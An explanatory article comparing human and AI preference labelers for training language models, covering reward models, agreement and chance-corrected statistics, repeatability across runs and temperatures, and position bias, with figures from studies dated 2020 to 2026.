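# AI feedback and human feedback compared on labeling consistency

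## How preference labels are made and what it means for them to be consistent

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that developers train in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Much of post-training depends on comparisons in which a person or an AI model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt.

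A labeler is the person or AI model that compares responses and picks the preferred one, and a preference label is the record of that choice. People supply the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and an AI model supplies them in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People disagree with one another about these comparisons, and the same person may choose differently on a second look. Developers can make an AI labeler much more consistent, for instance by switching off the random sampling in its output. This lets researchers ask how much the inconsistency of human labelers has affected the assistants trained on their labels.

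*JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to assess quality, describes preference labels and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision when no automatic check can verify an answer. A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader applies to a response. The two forms overlap, since researchers also use rubrics to generate synthetic preference labels.

### From one prompt to a trained policy

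*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows two responses to the instruction "What are the five most common causes of stress among people?" One names work, money, relationships, health and family in a single sentence. The other is a numbered list with some explanation of each cause. Suppose a labeler compares the two and picks the list.

Both responses usually come from the same model, which developers have fine-tuned on written demonstrations but not yet trained on preferences. The label records only which of the two responses was preferred. Because each label covers a single pair, developers collect thousands of them and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any response to any prompt.

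The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The chance that a response wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

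Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the labeler picked. If the reward model gave the list a probability of 88% and the labeler picked the list, the loss is about 0.13. If the labeler picked the short answer, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

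Conflicting labels narrow the gap between the reward model's scores for two responses. If labelers prefer the list in three out of four very similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the model gives the list a 75% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1. Carelessness and differences in taste narrow the gap in the same way.

The reward model then takes the labeler's place. The policy, which is the language model in training, writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward responses that score well. Dubois and colleagues use an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which maximizes the average of

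$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{policy}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $r$ the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what labelers want, so past a certain point in training its score can keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

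Some developers train the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy's own probabilities. With or without a reward model, developers often judge the result by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a labeler prefers the new policy's response to another model's.

### Three ways to produce the label

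Dubois and colleagues recruited crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In their guidelines, they asked raters to consider whether a response was helpful, accurate and natural in its language, and which response they preferred aesthetically, but left the final decision to each rater's own judgment and preference. Raters could mark a response as better or only slightly better, and about 18% of the labels were "slightly better". The researchers then merged the two grades, so a slight preference counted as much as a clear one.

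The researchers also screened the raters. From 34 candidates, they kept 16 who agreed with the researchers' own answers on more than 70% of a 25-question test. During the project, they dropped a rater whose choices matched those of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, only about half the time. A set of "human labels" can therefore reflect its organizers' views, and even an AI model's, before any training begins.

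The wording of the guidelines also matters. In earlier work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had asked crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless response. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), they suspected that this had produced many labels favoring evasive answers. For their new comparison tests, they told workers to prefer, among equally harmless responses, the one that engaged with the question.

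In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2, a general-purpose model with no special training as a labeler. Their prompt began with instructions, which either simply asked which response was better or gave detailed guidance like that given to human raters. Worked examples could follow. The prompt then presented the material to judge, with its two candidate responses, and ended with a line for the model to complete with "1" or "2".

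The researchers used the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2", rather than its written answer, and rescaled them to add up to one. The result is a soft label, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other, which has a gradation that a single human choice lacks. The reward model trains on these proportions. The order of the responses affected the labeler's preferences, especially when the labeler was a smaller model, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. In some runs, they also had the model write out its reasoning before they extracted the probabilities.

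Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling. Their human evaluators had no significant preference between policies trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels, in either summarization or helpful dialogue.

Bai and colleagues had people label which responses were more helpful and an AI model label which were more harmless. The AI model applied a constitution, which is a written set of principles.

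1. The researchers had a helpful model criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers, and fine-tuned a second model on the rewritten versions. They gave this second model prompts designed to draw out harmful behavior and sampled two responses to each.
2. They put the conversation and both responses into a multiple-choice question for a separate feedback model, together with one principle drawn at random from a set of 16. One of these asked for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
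3. They took the feedback model's probabilities for options A and B as a soft label.
4. They mixed 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and trained one reward model on the whole.

People still wrote the principles, the worked examples in the labeling prompt and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. Because the principle is drawn at random, the same pair could receive different labels on different draws, which builds some inconsistency into the procedure. Bai and colleagues found that varying the principles made the reward model more robust than using a single principle.

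They also found that soft labels led to much better results than all-or-nothing labels. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. They judged these effects informally, by the quality of the responses, and did not run a controlled test of label confidence.

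### Human and AI feedback in 2026

These published procedures date from 2022 to 2024 and are now outdated, since developers have moved on to far more capable models. Anthropic's recent documents describe using both human and AI feedback. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among its training techniques, and says that crowdworkers help improve its models through "preference selection". In January 2026, when it published a new constitution for Claude, Anthropic explained that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses.

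Later documents give less detail. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again reports that crowdworkers do preference selection, but its account of training mentions neither RLHF nor RLAIF. Neither system card's description of training gives the proportion of human to AI labels, so readers cannot work out from these descriptions how much each contributed to a current model.

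### Agreement, repeatability and chance

A labeler can be consistent in several senses. Repeatability is how often one labeler gives the same answer when shown the same pair of responses again. Inter-rater agreement is how often two labelers choose the same response from a pair. A labeler can be perfectly repeatable and still disagree with everyone else.

Researchers most often want to measure an AI labeler's agreement with a human reference. Lee and colleagues first convert each soft label into a choice of the more probable response, so 0.6 against 0.4 becomes a vote for the first response, and a probability of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. They then calculate the share of pairs on which this choice matches the human one.

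An agreement score depends on the reference labels as well as on the labeler. If an AI labeler always picks the response that most people would pick, and the reference is a single rater who disagrees with the majority on 30% of pairs, the AI labeler will score only 70%. A majority vote of several raters is a steadier reference. The score also depends on which pairs are compared. For summarization, Lee and colleagues measured agreement only on pairs where the human rater had expressed high confidence, which are likely to be easier.

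Raw agreement also includes agreement by luck. Two labelers who flip coins will agree on about half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeler used each label as often as they actually did but chose independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

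For example, two labelers judge the same 100 pairs and agree on 74. Each picks the response on the left 80 times. By chance, they would both pick left on 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both pick right on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. If each labeler had picked left 50 times, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74 matches would give a kappa of 0.48.

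Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which it estimates by pooling everyone's labels. It can handle more than two labelers and missing labels. In the example, it is also about 0.19.

Neither statistic corrects for every way labelers can agree without judging the quality of the responses. If two labelers always pick the longer response, and researchers shuffle which response appears on the left, both labelers will pick left about half the time and agree on every pair. Kappa will then be 1, even though the labelers considered only length.

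### A labeler's variance and bias

Dubois and colleagues collected several labels for each pair and calculated two error rates, to separate random inconsistency from systematic bias. A labeler's variance is the share of pairs on which a single label differs from the majority of that labeler's other labels on the same pair. Its bias is the share of pairs on which the labeler's majority choice differs from the majority choice of human raters. Both are rates of disagreement, unlike the standard statistical measures of the same names.

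A labeler that always picks the longer response has zero variance, and its bias equals the share of pairs on which most people prefer the shorter one. Variance indicates random error, which varies between judgments and cancels out when many labels are averaged, while bias indicates systematic error, which goes in the same direction each time and so remains after averaging.

When each pair is labeled only a few times, random error raises the measured bias. A labeler that errs purely at random on 30% of its labels will still have the wrong majority on about 22% of pairs after three labels, and on about 8% after eleven. For people, the repeated labels come from different raters, so human variance combines each rater's own inconsistency with real differences of opinion. Human bias is zero by definition, because the human majority is the standard. If most raters prefer a confident but false answer,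 the measure counts that preference as correct.

An experiment could in principle measure the effect of random human rater error by replacing human labels with more consistent ones while keeping the prompts, responses, number of labels, bias, and training the same. If the resulting policy were no better, that would mean random human error had done little harm. These conditions are hard to meet because replacing people with an AI model usually changes the bias as well as the variance, and often the instructions and the form of the label too. A gain from more consistent labels could then cancel against a loss from new systematic errors, leaving the win rate unchanged.

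## How often AI labelers agree with human raters, and human raters with each other

Human raters who follow the same instructions still disagree on a quarter or more of the response pairs they compare. An AI labeler's agreement with people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other.

Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels for summaries of Reddit posts. PaLM 2 L, the largest of their three labelers, matched the human label on 78.0% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who collected the human labels, had estimated agreement between people at 73–77%. This comparison favors the AI labeler, because Lee and colleagues tested PaLM 2 only on high-confidence pairs, while the human range covers the whole dataset. With its best prompts and no confidence filter, PaLM 2 L matched the human label on 69.1% of pairs for helpfulness and 72.1%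 for harmlessness.

The labeler's size affected agreement far more than most changes to its instructions did. On summaries, agreement was 73.8% for the middle-sized PaLM 2 and 62.7% for the smallest. The largest model reached 76.1% with the plainest prompt and 78.0% with detailed instructions and written reasoning. Worked examples did not help on summaries, and using eight of them lowered agreement to 69.8%. The researchers chose the best of eleven prompts using the same pairs they used to report the result, which slightly inflates the 78.0%.

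Averaging several judgments normally reduces random error, so Lee and colleagues also used random sampling to have PaLM 2 L write 16 rationales for each pair, then averaged the resulting probabilities. Agreement fell to 76.2% at the least random setting and to 72.8% at the most random. Results with four rationales were within 0.4 points of those with 16. If leftover random error had caused the drop, 16 rationales should have done better than four. They suspect that sampling produced worse reasoning, which averaging would not fix.

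### Agreement rates from 2023 to 2026

Other researchers measured agreement on general instructions, where a rater may have many reasons to prefer a response. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had four people and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge 500 pairs of responses. They used the majority choice of three of the people as the reference and scored the fourth person and the model against it. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had three students and GPT-4 judge 400 pairs, then compared GPT-4 with each student and with the students' majority choice.

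Two further studies checked labels as part of larger projects. In *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, GPT-4 Turbo scored responses one at a time, and three people compared the responses in a sample of the resulting pairs. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared trained in-house experts with outside raters from the general public, and both groups with a labeler built mainly on GPT-4.

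The AI labelers in all these studies are now several generations old, so their agreement rates are best treated as historical. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models classified texts rather than comparing responses. The study took one concept, such as negative campaigning or gun control, from each of 14 published political science studies. Thirteen models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, decided whether the concept applied to each of 100 texts per study.

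| Study | Year | Task | Items | Ties counted? | Reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2024 | Summaries | 3,000–4,000 | No | Human label, confident pairs only | PaLM 2 L 78.0%; smallest PaLM 2 62.7%; between people 73–77% on the whole dataset |
| Lee and colleagues | 2024 | Helpful dialogue | 3,000–4,000 | No | Human label | PaLM 2 L 69.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | 2024 | Harmless dialogue | 3,000–4,000 | No | Human label | PaLM 2 L 72.1% |
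| Bansal and colleagues | 2023 | General instructions | 500 | Yes, with half credit | Majority of three people | Fourth person 62.7%; GPT-3.5-Turbo 60.5% |
| Cui and colleagues | 2024 | General instructions | 400 | Yes | Single people | GPT-4 59.7%; between people 54.7–58.1% |
| Cui and colleagues | 2024 | General instructions | 400 | Yes | Majority of three people | GPT-4 68.6% |
| Yan and colleagues | 2024 | Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other questions | 209 | Yes | Experts | Outside raters 70% |
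| Yan and colleagues | 2024 | Pairs selected for human disagreement | 85 | Yes | Experts; outside raters | AI labeler 64% with experts, 44% with outside raters |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2024 | Helpfulness; harmlessness | 200 | No | Three people | GPT-4 Turbo 75.4%; 78.0% |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 2026 | Text classification, seven tasks with higher human agreement | 700 | No (yes-or-no labels) | Three doctoral students | Models 0.47–0.64, between students 0.61 (alpha) |
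| Nakamura and colleagues | 2026 | Text classification, seven tasks with lower human agreement | 700 | No (yes-or-no labels) | Three doctoral students | Models 0.29–0.44, between students 0.28 (alpha) |

The 2026 figures are averages of Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure, and cannot be read as percentages. They exclude the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse. The correction for chance is large where a concept was rare. For example, the students agreed 90% of the time on whether a text raised commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37.

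Nakamura and colleagues also found that recent medium-sized and large models performed about equally well, whereas in the PaLM 2 results a larger labeler agreed with people much more often. The difference may be because newer models are already close to the highest agreement that inconsistent human labels allow, although the two studies used different tasks.

### Ties, selected pairs and the choice of raters

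The percentages in the table can't be ranked directly because the rules for ties differ. Labelers who guess at random would agree half the time with two options, but only a third of the time if "tie" is a third option and they use all three equally often. Adjusted for chance this way, GPT-4's 59.7% agreement with single raters is equivalent to about 70% with two options, close to PaLM 2 L's results on dialogue.

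Real labelers do not use the options equally. In one of Cui and colleagues' four sets of pairs, the human majority called 17.6% of comparisons ties, GPT-4 called 8.8% ties, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet called only 1.4% ties. Claude 3 Sonnet therefore had to differ from the human majority on at least 16% of these pairs. Given how often GPT-4 and the human majority chose each option, they would have agreed on about 45% of this set by chance, well above the third expected if they had used all three options equally.

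Bansal and colleagues gave half credit when only one side answered "equal", so labelers who guess evenly among the three options score 56%, and labelers who guess but never answer "equal" score 50%. The fourth person's 62.7% is therefore only about 7 to 13 points better than guessing. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 60.5%, and with 500 pairs the gap of 2.2 points could easily be due to sampling.

Some disagreement between people is mild. When Yan and colleagues compared experts with outside raters, the two groups chose opposite responses on only 4.5% of pairs. In the remaining disagreements, about 25% of all pairs, one group saw a difference in quality and the other did not. If raters could not choose a tie, many of these near-equal pairs would appear to be disagreements about which response was better.

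Agreement also depends on how researchers select the pairs. Zhou and colleagues had people check harmlessness labels from an older test set, RewardBench, and from their own. Agreement was 89.1% on RewardBench, where the choice was between a refusal and a harmful answer. It was 78.0% on their own pairs, which included cases where both responses were harmless and one was better. They built their pairs only from responses that GPT-4 Turbo had scored differently, which excluded ties.

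Selection affects Yan and colleagues' AI results even more. They describe a drop in agreement with experts, from about 70% for human annotators to about 64% for the AI labeler. But the human figure comes from 209 pairs, while the AI figure comes from 85 pairs that staff chose, focusing on cases where experts and outside raters had disagreed. The AI labeler's lower rate may therefore reflect harder pairs rather than a worse labeler. With only 85 pairs, the 64% could also be off by about ten points in either direction.

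On the 85 pairs, the AI labeler agreed with the experts more often (64%) than with the outside raters (44%). Two studies of other kinds of labeling found a similar pattern. Nakamura and colleagues gave 165 crowdworkers a selection of their texts, half of them the ones the models had disagreed on most, and the crowdworkers agreed with the doctoral students less than the models did. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had linguistics students, one trained linguist and several models label evaluative language in TED talks. The models' labels matched the trained linguist's best, while the students did not reach high agreement. An AI labeler can therefore score poorly against crowdworkers and well against specialists on the same material.

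### How high agreement can go

Even a perfect labeler will disagree with raters who make mistakes. Suppose every pair has one better response, each rater picks it with probability $p$, and raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Suppose two human raters each pick the better response with probability $p$, independently of each other. If they agree on 66% of pairs, $p$ is about 0.78. A labeler that always picked the better response would then agree with a single rater on only about 78% of pairs, because the rater would be wrong on the rest.

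Now take an AI labeler that picks the better response with probability $q$. Its agreement with a single rater is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

If this is 65%, $q$ is about 0.77. The AI labeler is then right almost exactly as often as a human rater, even though it disagrees with a third of the human labels.

The 65% agreement rate doesn't show what kind of mistakes the AI labeler makes. The rate would be the same whether the labeler chose wrongly at random 23% of the time or got the same 23% of pairs wrong on every attempt.

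A majority vote raises agreement because it removes some of the raters' random mistakes. If each of three raters is right 78% of the time, their majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.88$$

A perfect labeler's agreement rises from 78% with one rater to 88% with the majority. The agreement of the AI labeler that is right 77% of the time rises from 65% to 70%, even though its choices are the same in both comparisons.

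In Cui and colleagues' study, GPT-4's agreement rose from 59.7% with individual students to 68.6% with their majority. This is partly because a majority is a steadier reference, which would raise the score of any labeler that is right more often than not. Cui and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that GPT-4 reflects people's collective preferences better than individual ones. Each student agreed with the majority of the other three judges on only 60.3–63.3% of pairs, but these figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 68.6% because GPT-4 was one of those three judges. Bansal and colleagues made the comparison fair by scoring the fourth person and the model against the same three people.

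The calculation also explains how a machine can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Human agreement of 73–77% on summaries implies that each rater is right 84–87% of the time, so even a perfect labeler would agree with one rater only that often. A reward model that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels matched 79.3% of a separate set of human preferences. Training on many labels averages out some of the mistakes, so a reward model can be more accurate than a typical rater.

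These results depend heavily on the assumption that raters err independently. Suppose instead that all raters prefer the same wrong response on 10% of pairs and err independently on the rest. For overall agreement to stay at 66%, they must agree on about 62% of the other pairs, which means each rater is right on about 75% of those and on 67% of all pairs. A perfect labeler would agree with a single rater only 67% of the time, while a labeler that repeated the shared mistakes and was otherwise perfect would agree 77% of the time. Researchers who choose the labeler with the highest agreement could therefore choose one that copies people's shared errors.

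### Disagreement that is not error

The calculation also assumes that each pair has one right answer. If everyone agreed on 32% of pairs and people were evenly split on the rest, because some like brief answers and others like detailed ones, two people drawn at random would agree 66% of the time without either making a mistake. No labeler could then agree with individual raters more than 66% of the time, so an AI labeler at 65% would have almost no room to improve.

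With the same 66% agreement between people, the limit for a labeler that always sides with the majority could therefore be anywhere from 66% to 78%. It is 78% if every pair divides people to the same degree, and lower if disagreement is concentrated in some pairs. Researchers need several labels on each pair to find out which case is closer to the truth.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined datasets in which several people labeled each pair of responses. They sorted the causes of disagreement into four classes: unclear requests, differences over style, differences over whether the assistant should have refused, and annotation errors. Most of the disagreements did not fit the common assumption that disagreement is noise. They also found that standard reward models could not distinguish a response that everyone preferred from one that only a majority preferred.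 AI judges, too, consistently picked a winner on pairs that had divided people.

If people are evenly split on a pair of responses and an AI labeler always picks the same one, the AI labels will be more consistent without being more accurate. Replacing the human labels with the AI labels would remove some random error, but also information about a real difference in people's preferences.

The 2026 results on text classification support the idea that disagreement is concentrated in certain items. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one student's labels at a time and checked whether the other two students agreed on each text. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched the set-aside label on about 89% of texts where the other two students agreed and about 66% where they disagreed. In the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

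The models also disagreed with one another more often on the texts that divided people. In the tasks with higher human agreement, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8% of the time when the students were unanimous and 25% of the time when the students were split. The crowdworkers showed the same tendency. These patterns suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the texts or the instructions rather than from a weakness specific to one kind of labeler.

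People and models might both struggle with a text that is merely difficult, so these results do not prove that the disputed texts lack a right answer. To test the effect of the instructions, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, which asked whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include, and guidance on mixed cases. The students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

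Much of the original disagreement on that task was therefore about what the question meant. Clearer rules can also raise agreement by deciding things raters would otherwise have judged for themselves. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category may increase agreement while making the labels less valid. Similarly, telling raters to prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers would make their preference labels more consistent, but it would replace their own preferences about length with the instruction writer's.

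The human figures in this study are probably lower than trained raters could achieve, since the students had no practice round and did not discuss difficult cases. The researchers omitted both steps so that people and models would work from the same written instructions. Labeling political texts also differs from rating assistant responses, where raters are often asked for their own preference and may have good reasons to disagree.

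Where disagreement remains, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing each disputed item into one category. They calculate the result twice, counting every ambiguous item first as "no" and then as "yes". To find the ambiguous items in a large collection, they use disagreement among models as a first guide and correct it with a random sample that people review. The same method could apply to win rates. If a policy wins 45 of 80 clear comparisons and another 20 are ambiguous, its win rate is between 45% and 65%.

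## Whether a labeler gives the same answer twice

People often argue for AI labelers on the grounds that they are more consistent than humans. Testing this directly requires giving a labeler a pair of responses it has already judged, because rates of agreement between labelers don't show whether each one repeats its own answers. Researchers have repeated the prompt exactly, reversed the order of the two responses, and changed what the labeler is told about its earlier choice. The same AI labeler can do very well on one of these tests and badly on another.

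### Repeating the same prompt

Two recent studies gave AI labelers the same prompts several times and got very different results. Both used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which a labeler chooses between two assistants' answers or calls a tie. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between each model's own runs. Alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model, and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations.

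Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 17 models three to five times each. On MT-Bench, the models' average alpha was 0.944, and the lowest was 0.888, for MiniMax M2.7. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labeled for objective correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding, the average was 0.913 and the lowest was 0.840.

The most likely reason for the gap is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Norman and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always picked the most probable word. Haldar and Hockenmaier set it to 0.6, the recommended default for the models they used.

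Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 70% and option B a probability of 30%. At a temperature of 1, it picks each option at those rates, and two runs agree 58% of the time. At 0.6, the probability of A rises to about 80%, and two runs agree about 68% of the time. At 0, the model picks A every time. The model's uncertainty is the same in all three cases, but repeated runs at a temperature of 0 don't show it. Soft labels preserve this information without repeated runs.

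Similar models appear in both studies, and their results support this explanation. Llama 3.3 70B had an alpha of 0.954 at temperature 0, while the closely related Llama 3.1 70B had 0.265 at temperature 0.6. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 at temperature 0, while the larger Qwen3-32B had 0.563 at temperature 0.6. The task format can't explain the gap, since the models in both studies chose between two answers and could declare a tie.

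Other differences may have contributed. Haldar and Hockenmaier asked the model for an explanation before the verdict, and two runs have many chances to diverge over a long explanation. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that have it, so their figures may not apply to labelers that reason at length. Neither team ran one model at both temperatures on MT-Bench, so the exact contribution of temperature is unknown.

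Even at temperature 0, most of the models sometimes changed their verdicts. Hosting services process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences between runs can probably change a close verdict. Companies also update hosted models, sometimes without announcing it. Norman and colleagues collected all their data within five weeks and warn that their results are a snapshot. A project that labels data over many months could see more variation.

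### Whether repeatable verdicts are better verdicts

Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested what happens to accuracy when a labeler's answers stop varying. They used SummaC, a benchmark in which the labeler decides whether a summary is factually consistent with the original article. They compared the average of single runs at temperature 0.6, a majority vote of three such runs, and a run with sampling switched off.

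| Model | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The percentages are balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that repeatability trades off against performance, but the evidence for this is weak when the comparison is with a single sampled run. Switching off sampling lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the typical variation between runs of the same model.

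A majority vote over repeated runs beat the average single run by 1.2 to 2.5 points because it removed some of each model's random errors. With sampling off, the model makes the same errors every time, so repeating the prompt can't help remove them. Turning sampling off makes some of the labeler's random error systematic across repeated prompts, without making the labels more accurate.

Voting may not help every labeler. When Lee and colleagues averaged PaLM 2's judgments over several sampled rationales, its agreement with people fell. Adding worked examples and step-by-step reasoning to the prompt did not make Haldar and Hockenmaier's models more repeatable, as each model's alpha on SummaC stayed within about 0.02 of its original value.

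### How often people repeat themselves

To show that AI labelers are more repeatable than people, researchers would need to have the same human raters label the same pairs twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that existing benchmarks contain no such data. Some, including MT-Bench, have labels from several people for each item, but these only show how often different people agree. The human variance that Dubois and colleagues measured in *AlpacaFarm* has the same limitation.

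Other fields, such as essay grading and clinical diagnosis, routinely measure how consistent each rater is. In language research, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) studied this consistency in hate-speech labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend collecting the same kind of data for preference labels, partly because human repeatability would show how much to reasonably expect from an AI labeler.

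Agreement between people does at least give a lower limit. Suppose one rater picks the first of two responses with probability $p_1$ each time, and another picks it with probability $p_2$. If every judgment is independent, then

$$\text{average repeatability} - \text{agreement between the two} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

The right-hand side can't be negative, so on average the raters must match their own earlier choices at least as often as they match each other. For example, if $p_1$ is 90% and $p_2$ is 50%, the first rater repeats a choice 82% of the time and the second 50%, for an average of 66%, but they agree with each other only 50% of the time. If people agree with one another on 66% of pairs, they could repeat their own choices, on average, anywhere from 66% to 100% of the time. This assumes their tastes stay the same between the two sittings.

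On MT-Bench, alpha between different people was 0.478, so each person's alpha with themselves should be at least about that high. Llama 3.1's alpha with itself at a temperature of 0.6 was only 0.265, so it was probably less repeatable than the human raters. The other two models scored 0.507 and 0.563, only slightly above 0.478, and people's alpha with themselves could easily be as high or higher.

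The models that Norman and colleagues ran at temperature 0 were far above the human lower limit. They are plausibly more repeatable than people, but the size of the difference is unknown without repeated human labels. The common claim about AI consistency therefore rests largely on comparing a model's agreement with itself to the agreement between different people.

### Reversing the order of the responses

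The order in which two responses appear doesn't affect which is better, so if a labeler changes its verdict when the order is reversed, at least one of its verdicts depends on something other than quality. Norman and colleagues tested for this by presenting every pair in both orders.

| Model | MT-Bench: alpha on identical prompts | MT-Bench: verdict changed with order | JudgeBench: alpha on identical prompts | JudgeBench: verdict changed with order |
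|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 0.892 | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 15.6% |
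| Average of all 17 models | 0.944 | 9.9% | 0.913 | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 models on identical prompts, on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. But reversing the order of the answers changed its verdict more often than any other model's on MT-Bench, and more often than any except GPT-4o-mini's on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable, and reversing the order rarely changed its verdict. Someone who only repeated identical prompts would have found the two models about equally reliable.

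Qwen's inconsistency on JudgeBench also limits its accuracy. The labels there are based on correctness, so two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. Qwen's verdict changed between the two orders on 36.7% of pairs, so its accuracy averaged over both orders can be at most about 82%.

MiniMax M2.7 was among the least repeatable models on identical prompts, so part of its 18.1% on MT-Bench is probably variation between runs rather than an effect of position. Norman and colleagues therefore also measured position bias, or how far a model's verdicts favor one position overall. It was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B but 0.020 for MiniMax M2.7, whose changes went in both directions and mostly canceled out.

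Larger models have been less sensitive to the order of the options since at least PaLM 2 in 2023. Lee and colleagues asked PaLM 2 models of three sizes to compare each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often each model picked the same position twice. The largest model did so on 18% of pairs, the middle-sized one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. A labeler that picked at random would do so on about 50%. When the models picked the same position twice, the largest chose the first position 94% of the time, while the middle-sized and smallest chose the second position 91% and 99% of the time.

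These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2026 ones because Norman and colleagues allowed ties on MT-Bench, so a change from a win to a tie also counts as a changed verdict. A labeler's size and generation don't reliably predict how often its verdicts will change with the order of the answers. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 changed 11.4% of its verdicts, while the older Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7%. On JudgeBench, Llama changed 25.3% and GPT-5.4 changed 10.5%.

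### How position bias affects the labels

If a project shuffles the order of the responses, position bias adds random error to the labels. Suppose a labeler always picks the first response when it can't tell which is better. Shuffling decides which response comes first, so the labels on those pairs are random. Repeating the identical prompt won't reveal this error, because the responses stay in the same order.

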